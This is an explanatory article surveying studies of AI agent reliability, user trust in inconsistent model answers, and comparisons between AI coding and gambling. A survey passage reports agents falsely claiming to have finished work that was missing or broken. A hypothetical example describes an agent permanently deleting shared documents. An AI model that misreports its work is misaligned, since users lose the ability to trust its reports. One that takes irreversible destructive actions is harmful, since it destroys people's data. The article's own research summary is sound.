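*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows two terms from psychological testing: test-retest reliability, for agreement between repeated runs of a prompt, and parallel-forms reliability, for agreement between versions of it that differ only in irrelevant details. The Princeton University study by Rabanser and colleagues looked at both kinds in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026:

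- **OpenAI:** GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 at two reasoning settings, and GPT-5.5
- **Google:** Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash
- **Anthropic:** Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7

The results therefore do not cover later models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1.

Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran every task five times, and also tried reworded instructions, simulated tool failures and changes in data formats. They scored four aspects of reliability:

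- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar steps and cost a similar amount.
- **Robustness:** whether the agent copes with rewording, faults and new formats.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, and how much harm results.

The overall score is the average of the first three. Over the 24 months of releases, it rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

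Newer models broke fewer rules, and their confidence was closer to their average success rate, but they did not become much better at telling which tasks they had failed. A model that is 70% confident about every task and right 70% of the time has accurate confidence on average, but its scores don't help the user decide which results to check. On τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave confidence scores that were even modestly useful for this.

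Models usually recovered from broken tools, but several did much worse when given the same instructions in different words. This was more common on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a different web search. The τ-bench tasks allow fewer actions, so a misreading does less damage.

The scoring method may hide some progress. The formula for outcome consistency, (2*p* − 1)², gives 0.64 for a success rate of either 10% or 90%, so a model that improves from 10% to 50% on a hard task becomes more useful, but its consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0. This measure makes up only a ninth of the overall score. A bigger limitation may be that most models already scored close to the maximum for handling faults and new formats, so those scores had little room to rise.

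Other features of the study make the models look more consistent than they are. With five runs, a task that succeeds half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, because the observed successes and failures don't split evenly. The researchers also set the temperature to 0 where the model allowed it, and they acknowledge this may overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to perform best.

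### Why computer-use agents fail on reruns

Random token choice only partly explains why an agent succeeds at a task once and then fails at it. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested several explanations on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. An agent running on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten.

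The researchers removed the randomness from three smaller models, using greedy decoding and software that prevents rounding differences between batches. The share of tasks solved on all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. For each model, this share was still lower than the average share solved per run, so results still varied between runs. Small differences in the computer's state could explain the remaining variation. In a separate test with larger models, cosmetic changes to the screen reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's share from 61.2% to 55.7%.

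Unclear instructions were a more important cause. An agent may choose a different reasonable interpretation on each run, while the benchmark accepts only one. The researchers rewrote the instructions to make the requirements explicit, and separately let agents retry a failed task up to five times. This table shows the share of tasks each agent solved on all three runs:

| Model | Original instructions | Clearer instructions | Retries without an explanation | Retries with an explanation |
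|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

GPT-5 and Claude did slightly better with one attempt and clearer instructions than with several attempts and no explanation. Kimi gained much more from retrying. All three did best when a simulated user explained what had gone wrong.

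These gains are probably larger than an ordinary user would get. The researchers used the benchmark's scoring code to write the clearer instructions, and the simulated user also had information from the scoring. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a spreadsheet may not know which details will matter. Still, the results suggest that some apparent bad luck comes from requests that leave too much unspecified.

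Agents also vary because they choose different plans. Giving GPT-5 a plan based on its earlier runs, and then refining that plan, raised its share from 57.6% to 65.1%. Claude did slightly worse with such plans. The researchers suspect its plans were incomplete, because Claude often works through code, and the tool that reviewed its earlier runs had trouble detecting the changes the code made.

### Small failure rates over many steps

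Small errors add up on long agent tasks, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. An agent with a 99% success rate per step has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%.

Recovering from mistakes can have nearly the same effect. Suppose the agent notices 90% of its mistakes, and can undo the step and try it once more. A step then fails for good only if the agent misses the mistake or fails again:

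0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0011

The chance of completing all 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%, although the agent is no better at getting a step right the first time. If it notices only half its mistakes, the chance is about 60%.

Recovering from a failure requires a reliable sign that something has gone wrong. In the OSWorld experiment, the benchmark's scoring provided that sign, but an agent in real use may have to rely on its own judgment. Some steps also cannot be undone, and retrying does not correct a systematic error.

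The calculation also assumes that every step has the same, independent risk of failure. When failures are concentrated in certain tasks, multiplying the average success rate by itself gives a result that is far too low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 19.3% of its individual runs on Agents' Last Exam. If every task had had that chance of success, it would have passed about 0.03% of them five times in a row, but it did so on 13.8%.

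### Matching the measure to the use

The right measure depends on who checks the results and what a failure costs:

| Use | Most useful measure |
|---|---|
| Choosing between models for everyday questions | Average score on the same questions, with a margin of error for the difference |
| Writing code that a good test suite can check | pass@k, together with the cost of *k* attempts |
| Drafting documents that a person will review | Single-run success rate, and how well stated confidence separates good drafts from bad ones |
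| Handling refunds without human review | pass^k, including reworded requests, and the severity of failures |
| Suggesting ideas | Variety among the ideas that are good enough to use |

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. They suggest that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because programmers review the output before using it.

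A company that wants an agent to work unsupervised needs far more test runs than most benchmarks provide. An agent that succeeds at a task 55% of the time will pass five runs in a row about 5% of the time, so five passes are weak evidence of dependability. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 runs without a failure. Those runs should resemble the requests customers make, because an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" 300 times may still fail on "end my plan".

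Even a very low failure rate may be too high if the failures are severe. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average could make an agent look good even if it caused a catastrophe 1% of the time. They imagine two agents that manage files and each complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder, which takes seconds to fix, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

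## How inconsistent answers affect trust

A person who tries a language model a few times learns little about how often it succeeds. If each try has an independent 90% chance of success, about 59% of users will see no failures in their first five tries, 33% will see one, and 8% will see two or more.

These users could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same system. A standard way to estimate a success rate is to start by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* tries, the estimate is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After five tries, a user with five successes would estimate 86%, one with four would estimate 71%, and one with three would estimate 57%. With 50 tries each, nearly all users would see a success rate between 82% and 98%.

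Comparing a few results with a friend doesn't help users much in judging which model is more reliable. Suppose one person makes five tries with a model that succeeds 90% of the time, and another makes five with a model that succeeds 70% of the time. The person with the worse model will have the better record about 10% of the time, and the two records will be equal about 24% of the time.

An early failure may also distort users' trust for longer than early successes do. Users who give up after a failed first try never see the successes that would have corrected their opinion. Those who start with several successes keep going and eventually encounter a failure, but they learn from it only if they notice it. If users miss half of all failures, about 77% will notice none in five tries.

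These figures treat all requests as equally difficult. Someone who only asks about subjects that a model handles well could see 500 good answers and still not know how it does on other subjects.

### One answer or ten

Chat apps usually show one answer at a time, which hides how much the answers vary, though Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, could show three. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) tested whether seeing more answers changes what people think of a model.

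Each of 19 participants first answered one of four questions themselves: who invented the lightbulb, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, how to keep a healthy work-life balance, or a logic puzzle. They then read GPT-4's response in three formats: a single answer, ten answers, and another ten with similar passages highlighted in the same color. After each format, they filled in questionnaires about trust, mental effort and how human the system seemed. The format made no statistically significant difference to any of these.

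With only 19 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Effects in opposite directions may also have canceled out. Some participants found it reassuring that GPT-4 gave the same main answer about Jupiter every time, but its answers to the puzzle varied, and one participant concluded that it "has no idea what it's talking about." Only four or five people got each question, too few to compare the questions reliably. Most participants were graduate students, and the group leaned heavily toward computer science.

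The interviews were more informative than the questionnaires. Several participants used agreement among the ten answers to judge whether the answers were right. One said of a question that always gets the same main answer, "I wouldn't even check Google." Disagreement did not always lower trust. One participant took the differing facts about the lightbulb as a sign that the model knew a lot, and another thought that varied advice made the model seem more human.

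The logic puzzle shows how agreement can mislead. The task is to find which of three unrelated people has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest child in her family and has a brother. Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother. Olive is the youngest in hers and has a sister. The answer is Clarissa, because her brother must be older than she is. Keira's brother must be younger than she is, and the puzzle mentions no brother for Olive.

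The paper prints ten of GPT-4's answers. Seven open with "Keira has an elder brother", an eighth names only Keira, and two give Clarissa. Someone who skimmed the opening lines would count eight answers for Keira, the wrong person. But two of the answers that open with Keira finish with Clarissa, so four answers end with Keira and four with Clarissa. Of the other two, one concludes that nobody has an elder brother, and one stops without settling on anybody.

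Five of the ten answers state both that Keira has an elder brother and that her brother must be younger than her. This contradiction is better evidence of a mistake than the vote, and a reader could spot it in a single answer without solving the puzzle.

People may also become more confident in their answers when they question a model again themselves. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 9. They then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts such as "Explain step by step". They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. One reason they gave for the increase was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

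### Contradictions within one answer

In a larger experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer that the researchers had prepared in advance with GPT-4o and presented as coming from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of the answers each person saw were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The researchers measured reliance by how often participants chose the same answer as Theta.

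Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In the one about Brazil, Theta answered "yes" but gave a population of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants agreed with Theta's wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when it contradicted itself. The contradictions therefore helped participants reject wrong answers, though participants still agreed with Theta most of the time.

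The researchers did not plan these contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in some other way. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, avoided this problem in an experiment with 604 people in August 2025. They used similar questions and wrote right and wrong answers for Theta, each in a consistent and a self-contradictory version. One contradictory answer said that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that scuba diving was completely banned there.

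Participants agreed with about 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the contradictory ones. Whether Theta was right made no statistically reliable difference, presumably because the researchers had chosen questions that few people could answer from memory.

About three-quarters of the participants had first watched a video, under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The choice of video had little effect on overall reliance, and every group agreed with Theta between 74% and 77% of the time. But people who had watched the machine video, which explained how models generate text, agreed with only 57% of the contradictory answers, compared with 87% of the consistent ones. A short explanation of how a model works may therefore make people more alert to contradictions without making them distrust the model in general.

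That effect is modest, and the researchers measured it soon after the video. They made half of Theta's answers contradictory, far more than a user would normally see. Also, nothing important depended on the answers to the trivia questions.

### Interfaces that show disagreement

Blind people who use a language model to describe an image cannot check its description against the picture, so some run the same image through several apps to see whether the descriptions match. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) introduces a tool that does this automatically and reports a test of it with 15 blind and low-vision people.

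The tool collects nine descriptions of an image, three each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It merges them into one description that includes the alternatives, such as a coffee table with a marble, glass or wood top, and can show how many of the nine descriptions support each. It also produces a short summary of where the models' descriptions agree, where they differ and which details come from only one model.

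Each participant examined nine images, including a map, a chart and a medicine bottle. They received a single description for three of the images, a plain list of nine descriptions for another three, and the combined versions for the rest. They had up to four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable. The table leaves out comments about matters of opinion and a few irrelevant ones:

| | Single description | List of nine | Combined versions |
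|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unverifiable claims flagged | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The researchers report that participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with the combined versions as with a single description (2.62 per image instead of 0.53). That count includes mistaken flags and comments left out of the table. Counted separately, correct flags rose about fivefold and mistaken ones less than threefold, so mistakes fell from about 22% of the flags in the table to 13%. The participants seem to have become better at finding errors as well as more suspicious.

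It is unclear how much better participants became at catching errors. Nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and probably more errors, so participants could find more errors without catching a larger share of them. The researchers also chose images that models were likely to describe badly. On easy images, the same tool might mostly draw attention to trivial differences.

With only one description, participants had to rely on weaker clues, and they most often flagged something for lack of detail. One participant judged a chart description very reliable because it lacked words like "perhaps", although it contained serious factual errors. With several descriptions, participants based about 95% of their flags on differences between them. These differences occasionally misled them too. One participant distrusted a correct detail about Romania on a map because only some of the models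 had mentioned it, even though the others had not contradicted it.

The format matters because nine descriptions are a lot to remember, especially for someone listening to a screen reader. Thirteen of the 15 participants found the plain list too much to process, and 11 ranked the short summary first. Fewer than nine answers may be enough. In *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024), people read model-written passages that were sometimes inconsistent. The inconsistencies made readers think less of the model's ability but improved their comprehension, and the benefit was greatest when they read two passages.

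### Why the studies reach different results

Users can judge an answer more easily from a contradiction within it than from its disagreement with other answers. Anyone who reads the Brazil explanation carefully can see that its numbers do not support its conclusion. Users don't see disagreement between answers unless they ask again or the software shows several answers, and they then have to decide which answer to believe. In the Keira puzzle, the wrong name appeared most often in the answers' opening lines, but contradictions within the answers showed that something was wrong with that choice.

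The studies also measured different things. Swoopes and colleagues asked people how much they trusted the system as a whole, while the two experiments with Theta recorded whether people accepted a particular answer. A person can reject one contradictory answer without changing their general opinion of the system. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of chatbots and information search, distinguishes trust, a person's general attitude, from reliance, which is choosing the chatbot's answer. It also records whether the chatbot answered each participant's first question correctly, so analyses can account for first impressions.

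People's ratings of an answer can change much less than their reliance on it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, contradictions reduced agreement with wrong answers by nearly 14 percentage points, but participants' ratings of how well Theta had justified those answers fell only from 5.59 to 5.13 out of 7.

Trust and reliance can also respond differently to the same message. In an earlier experiment by Chen, Kim and colleagues with 470 people, those who watched the video about tools reported more trust in language models (4.77 out of 7) than those who watched the video about companions (4.31). Nine months later, the researchers showed the same videos to new participants and measured reliance. The two groups agreed with Theta about equally often.

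Instructions probably account for some of the remaining difference. Chen, Iyer and Pavel told participants to look for unreliable claims, which people seldom do when they only want to know what is in a bottle. Their large effect shows what people can find when they are looking for errors, but not that the tool would prompt them to look.

### What users say about unreliable answers

Surveys cover a much wider range of use than these experiments, but they rarely distinguish between inconsistent answers and answers that are simply wrong. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), one student complained that a model jumped "from pin number to pin number contradicting itself constantly." Others described invented sources, or code that looked right but did not work. Both problems can occur even when a model's answers are consistent.

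*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, which are false statements that sound plausible. About two-thirds of those who used language models had noticed them. When asked how this had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a large one.

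The survey itself caused some of the loss of trust. It included an example of a hallucination, and one participant wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure." This is an extreme case of the few-tries problem, because one striking failure outweighed all the answers the participant had seen before.

In the same survey, 38% said they always checked a model's answers, 51% said they sometimes did and 11% said they never did. People may check less than they report. Ryser and colleagues noticed that some participants who claimed to check everything also accepted the model's summaries without question. The researchers also cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. In the larger Theta experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source link.

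Many participants adjusted their trust to the importance of the task. One trusted the model completely when a mistake would not matter, but only "70-80%" when the answer had to be correct. This person may have meant that more checking is worthwhile when the stakes are higher, since the stakes do not change the chance that an answer is right.

The largest source of opinions is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, for which a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 users in December 2025. Unreliability was the most common concern, raised by 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3% and loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. People could raise several concerns, and for many of them unreliability was not the main one. Worry about jobs and the economy predicted how people felt about AI overall better than worry about unreliability did.

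About 37% of interviewees talked about AI's unreliability getting in the way of good decisions, and 79% of those had experienced this or seen it firsthand. Only 22% talked about AI improving decisions, although most of them were also speaking from experience. The same kinds of people often raised both points. For example, nearly half of the lawyers had run into unreliable answers, but lawyers were also the most likely to report that AI had helped them decide something.

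All the interviewees were Claude users, so people who had given up on AI after a few bad answers were probably underrepresented. Claude also sorted the responses into categories. Anthropic counted false citations, other inaccuracies and the burden of checking as unreliability, so the 26.7% does not measure how many people worry about getting a different answer each time.

### Lower trust and better-calibrated trust

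Calibrated trust rises and falls with how often a system is right. A person can become less trusting without becoming better calibrated. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. If a user becomes wary and rejects half of them at random, the remaining 50 will typically include 10 wrong ones, so the accepted answers are still 80% right. A user who learns to spot warning signs might instead reject 15 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones, which would make the accepted answers about 94% right.

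To judge whether an interface improves calibration, researchers need to know what it does to reliance on right answers as well as wrong ones. The larger Theta experiment provides both figures for explanations and sources. The last column is the average accuracy across right and wrong answers from Theta, which participants saw equally often:

| What Theta provided | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
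|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Even so, participants with sources did barely better than chance. The questions were unusually tricky, and most people did not open the links. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one link got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none. Some of that gap may be due to other differences between people who check sources and people who don't.

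The evidence on contradictions is less complete. None of the 12 explanations for right answers in that experiment contradicted itself, so the experiment could not show whether contradictions also put people off right answers. Chen, Kim and colleagues included contradictory right answers, but their main analysis assumed that a contradiction has the same effect on agreement whether the answer is right or wrong. If so, taking contradictions into account would not have helped people in their experiment, because contradictions were equally common in right and wrong answers. In ordinary use it should help, as long as wrong answers contradict themselves more often than right ones. GPT-4o's 24 explanations for the earlier experiment fit that pattern, with three contradictions among the wrong answers and none among the right ones.

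Surveys cannot show whether people's trust is well calibrated unless they also record how often the model was right. Ryser and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that users adjust their trust to the situation, but did not measure the accuracy of the answers those users received. The 49% whose trust did not change might have trusted the model about the right amount or far too much.

The experiments also used models that developers have since replaced, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models seldom contradict themselves on clear questions, so their users will see fewer of the warning signs that helped the participants. This is good for users if errors become rarer at the same rate. If contradictions disappear faster than errors, more of the remaining mistakes will resemble the answers that one researcher described to Anthropic as "internally consistent, confident, and wrong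 in subtle but compounding ways."

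## Unpredictable results and the urge to try again

Someone who gets a bad answer from a language model can ask again within seconds, and the next answer may be much better. Some software developers describe doing this late into the night. They argue that the unpredictability keeps them going, as it does gamblers at a slot machine.

### Rewards that come at random

The argument comes from research on operant conditioning, in which the consequences of an action make a person or animal more or less likely to repeat it. The psychologist B. F. Skinner put rats in a box with a lever that released food. According to *Co-Creative Vulnerability* (Morgan and Ackerman, 2026), a rat rewarded for every press would often keep pressing until it was full. When the food stopped, the rat gradually pressed less.

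Under variable-ratio reinforcement, the reward comes after an unpredictable number of presses, for example ten on average. Animals on this schedule press quickly and steadily, and they keep pressing longer after the food stops than animals that were rewarded for every press. One reason may be that each failure gives them little information. If every press has always produced food, a single failure suggests that something has changed. But when each press has a 10% chance of producing food, 20 presses in a row will all fail about 12% of the time even if nothing has changed.

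Slot machines pay out unpredictably. *Some thoughts on LLM coding*, a developer's blog post, argues that language models also reward users this way, because they sometimes perform surprisingly well and sometimes fail comically. Conditioning differs from addiction, however. Morgan and Ackerman describe conditioning as a neutral learning process that can also build healthy habits, whereas addiction is a compulsion that continues despite the harm it causes.

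*Just one more prompt*, a newsletter essay, describes a loop in which a developer types a request, an agent builds something, and the developer looks at the result without knowing whether it will be perfect or broken. Then the developer types another request. The cycle can take about thirty seconds. The essay argues that people work from 8 p.m. until 3 a.m. without having decided to, because they may decide forty separate times to continue for five more minutes.

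Speed matters because programmers used to have pauses, such as waiting for code to compile, when they might notice they were tired. But the essay goes too far in suggesting that coding agents are faster than slot machines. A thirty-second cycle allows 120 tries an hour, while Tasmania's three-second minimum spin time would allow up to 1,200 spins. An agent that works for an hour before reporting back is slower still.

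The low cost of each try may matter more. A monthly subscription makes an extra request seem free until the user reaches a limit, and unused credit can feel like waste. The essay suggests that a cheaper plan with a lower limit may help, because it forces people to stop.

### Dark flow

In *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (Thomas, 2026), an essay for the AI company fast.ai, Rachel Thomas explains more fully why the loop might be hard to leave. Vibe coding means having AI produce large amounts of code, often without intending to read it. Thomas compares it to flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption in a task. Flow requires a challenge that matches a person's skill and clear signs of how well they are doing. Gambling researchers use "dark flow" for a similar absorption that lacks these features.

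One source of dark flow is a loss that feels like a win. A player on a modern slot machine might bet 20 cents across several lines and get 15 cents back. The player has lost 5 cents, but the machine plays celebratory sounds. Thomas argues that a large amount of new code can have the same effect when it contains hidden bugs or is too complicated to maintain. Choosing between options the model offers may also give the developer a false sense of control.

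Some evidence supports the comparison with disguised losses. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of 203 developers in which 41% often found that agents claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. In one respect this is worse than the slot machine's 15-cent payout, because the player can compare the payout with the bet immediately, while a bug may not appear for months. But 83% of those surveyed thought agents reduced their workload, so most of these developers did not regard the work as a disguised loss overall.

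Thomas also cites an experiment by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The result shows that people can misjudge their own productivity, but the experiment did not test whether unpredictable results caused the misjudgment. It also used tools available in early 2025, so it is a poor guide to how much current agents help.

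Thomas's main example is the programmer Armin Ronacher, who described his own experience in *Agent Psychosis*. After a friend introduced him to Claude, Ronacher barely slept and spent two months "excessively prompting". He built many tools and felt great about them, then found that he did not use them or they did not work as he expected.

Thomas reads this as a series of losses disguised as wins. Ronacher's explanation has less to do with chance. He writes that building things had become so easy that using or polishing them was hard by comparison. A person can overproduce for that reason even with a perfectly predictable tool. Ronacher still calls coding agents "a huge productivity boost" and says good results depend on the user's knowledge and on giving the agent enough context.

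Other developers directly compare AI coding to gambling. VS Notes' *AI Coding is Gambling* describes the work as "pulling a slot machine with a custom message", and its author wonders whether the extra hours spent coding reflect greater efficiency or just waiting for the jackpot. This testimony is sincere, but people who feel hooked are more likely to write about it than people who stop easily at the end of the workday.

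### What researchers have measured

The behavior recorded in usage logs is less dramatic. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent to coding assistants in 11,579 chat sessions. The median session had only three messages, and the longest had 156. The researchers also identified a group of 896 long sessions with a median of 27 messages.

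Some developers kept trying without adding much information. Tang and colleagues describe messages such as "still not working" as low-effort probes. Such a message can be sensible, because if the assistant finds the fault, the developer avoids diagnosing it, and if not, the developer can supply more detail later. About 4% of all messages reported that an earlier fix had failed.

Some repetition is probably missing from the logs, because they do not consistently record clicks on the regenerate button, the part of a chat window most like a slot machine's lever. Developers also often continued the same task in a new session, so some short sessions were part of longer stretches of work. The logs also cannot show whether someone continued out of compulsion or because the work was going well.

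Resending the same request may be rare among people learning to program. In *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches*, Pădurean, Blake and colleagues (2026) asked students in an introductory course how they responded when a model produced incorrect code. They classified the answers of 174 students who had made at least one mistake. Most often, students clarified what they wanted. The researchers found only one case of resubmitting the same prompt, which they called "gambling". That student made good use of the variation by comparing the outputs to work out what the model had not understood. The answers were self-reported, however, and some students may have preferred not to mention mindless retries.

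Research on chatbot design has addressed the slot machine theory more directly. According to *Sycophancy and Addiction* (2026), Shen and Yoon named varying responses as one of four "dark addiction patterns" in a 2025 paper, arguing that uncertain rewards tend to increase the release of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to reward. Their argument about interfaces was theoretical, and a later study by the same two researchers and others gave it little support.

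*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 334 Reddit entries about people's own addictive use of chatbots. Most of the cases the researchers could classify involved role-play or companionship. Users linked their problems to design features including customization, constant agreement and instant replies. One user blamed the variety of new responses, but unpredictability was not among the main features the researchers identified. Their central explanation was that users can get exactly what they want with almost no effort, which is nearly the opposite of playing a slot machine, where most attempts win nothing.

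A survey of 119 software practitioners also found few signs of compulsion, though work use may differ from role-play. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports that most participants said they relied on language models because the tools made them more productive. A smaller number had difficulty moderating their use or felt emotionally attached. The researchers designed the survey to explore experiences, so it cannot show how common such problems are.

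None of these studies separates the effect of unpredictable output from the effects of speed, convenience, praise or useful results. An experiment could do so by giving two groups tools with the same average success rate. One tool would always succeed on the same half of the tasks, like Model A, and the other would have a 50% chance of success on each attempt at any task, like Model B. If the slot machine theory is right, people using the second tool should keep retrying longer after it has stopped being worthwhile.

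### Whether using AI is gambling

The strongest objection to the comparison is that users can improve their odds. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target image by writing prompts for one of OpenAI's DALL-E image generators. Each person made at least ten attempts, and the top 20% of scorers received a bonus.

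People using the newer DALL-E 3 produced closer matches than people using DALL-E 2. To find out why, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. This produced only 51% of the improvement, and the other 49% came from people adapting their prompts to the better model. Slot machine players cannot make a comparable gain by learning how to play. Luck cannot easily explain the difference, because the researchers averaged the scores of ten images for every prompt.

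The results of prompting can also be useful afterwards. *Just one more prompt* reports the writer Daniel Miessler's view that, even if this is an addiction, it is an addiction to creating things. A working program can save its owner time every week, whereas a slot machine spin can only pay out money.

Casinos choose slot machines that pay players less, as a group, than they bet. No one sets a similar losing average for AI answers, and AI companies have no similar reason to make answers fail, because dissatisfied customers can leave. Companies may still profit from holding people's attention. Morgan and Ackerman argue that praise and endless conversation can keep users talking after they have what they came for, though this concern is more about flattery than about how often answers fail.

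The comparison is also weak when the model usually succeeds. A user who gets a good answer 19 times in 20 is more like a rat that gets food for every lever press than one on a variable schedule. Unpredictable rewards are more likely on tasks near the limit of a model's ability.

Poker shows why these objections do not settle the matter. Skill changes the odds, and a strong player can make money over a lifetime, but poker is still gambling. A player who wins on average can still stay at the table all night and neglect everything else. Similarly, building valuable software does not make up for sleeping only three hours a night.

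Risking something on an uncertain result is too broad a definition of gambling, because it would include applying for a job and planting a crop as well as every use of AI. It is more useful to ask whether a person keeps trying after another attempt is probably no longer worth it.

### When to stop trying

Suppose one more try costs *c*, success is worth *V*, and the try succeeds with probability *p*. The average gain from the try is *pV* − *c*, so it is worthwhile only when

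pV > c

For example, a developer could fix a bug by hand in 60 minutes, and each attempt with an agent takes 5 minutes of the developer's time. Another attempt is worthwhile if the agent's chance of success is above 5/60, or about 8.3%. At a 30% chance, an attempt saves 0.3 × 60 − 5 = 13 minutes on average.

If *p* is known and never changes, earlier failures don't affect whether another try is worthwhile. A developer with a 30% chance of success on each try should try a seventh time after six failures. A slot machine's odds don't change after a loss either, but the expected payout, *pV*, is below the price of a play, *c*, from the start, so someone who cares only about money should never play.

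People can easily underestimate *c*, which includes the time spent waiting for the output and checking it. If the developer counts only the 30 seconds needed to type the request, the break-even chance falls from 8.3% to 0.8%, and almost any retry looks worthwhile. One engineer in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) described a point where "time spent on prompting and reviewing exceeds the time savings". Other people may also lose time, since 55% of respondents to one question had handled colleagues' work that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week.

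Each try saves less time on average if some faulty fixes look correct. Suppose each try also has a 10% chance of producing a faulty fix that the developer accepts, and that repairing the damage later takes two hours. These repairs add an average of 12 minutes per try, which reduces the gain from 13 minutes to 1.

In practice, users do not know *p*, and each failure is evidence that it is low. How quickly their estimate should fall depends on what they believed at the start. The table compares two starting beliefs. In one, every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. In the other, the agent is equally likely to fail every time or to succeed on half its tries.

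| Failures so far | Chance that the next try works, if every success rate was equally likely | Chance that the next try works, if the task may be impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | 6% |
| 10 | 8.3% | less than 0.1% |

With a break-even chance of 8.3%, the developer should stop after ten failures under the first belief but after three under the second. The second belief is often more realistic for coding agents, which tend to repeat their mistakes on the same task.

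*RECAP* (2026), which describes a system for recording how students program with AI, gives an example of a student who kept retrying for too long. Over 11 minutes, the student repeatedly pasted in the same error message. Each time, the model confidently identified a different cause and edited the code. Each edit removed the immediate problem but brought the original error back on the next request. The returning error was a sign that the model had misunderstood something, so another identical request had little chance of working.

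The rule applies to repeating the same approach. Reading the faulty code or giving the model a missing fact can raise *p* and may justify further tries. Adding a phrase that once preceded a success probably will not raise *p*. *Some thoughts on LLM coding* warns that random rewards encourage this kind of superstition.
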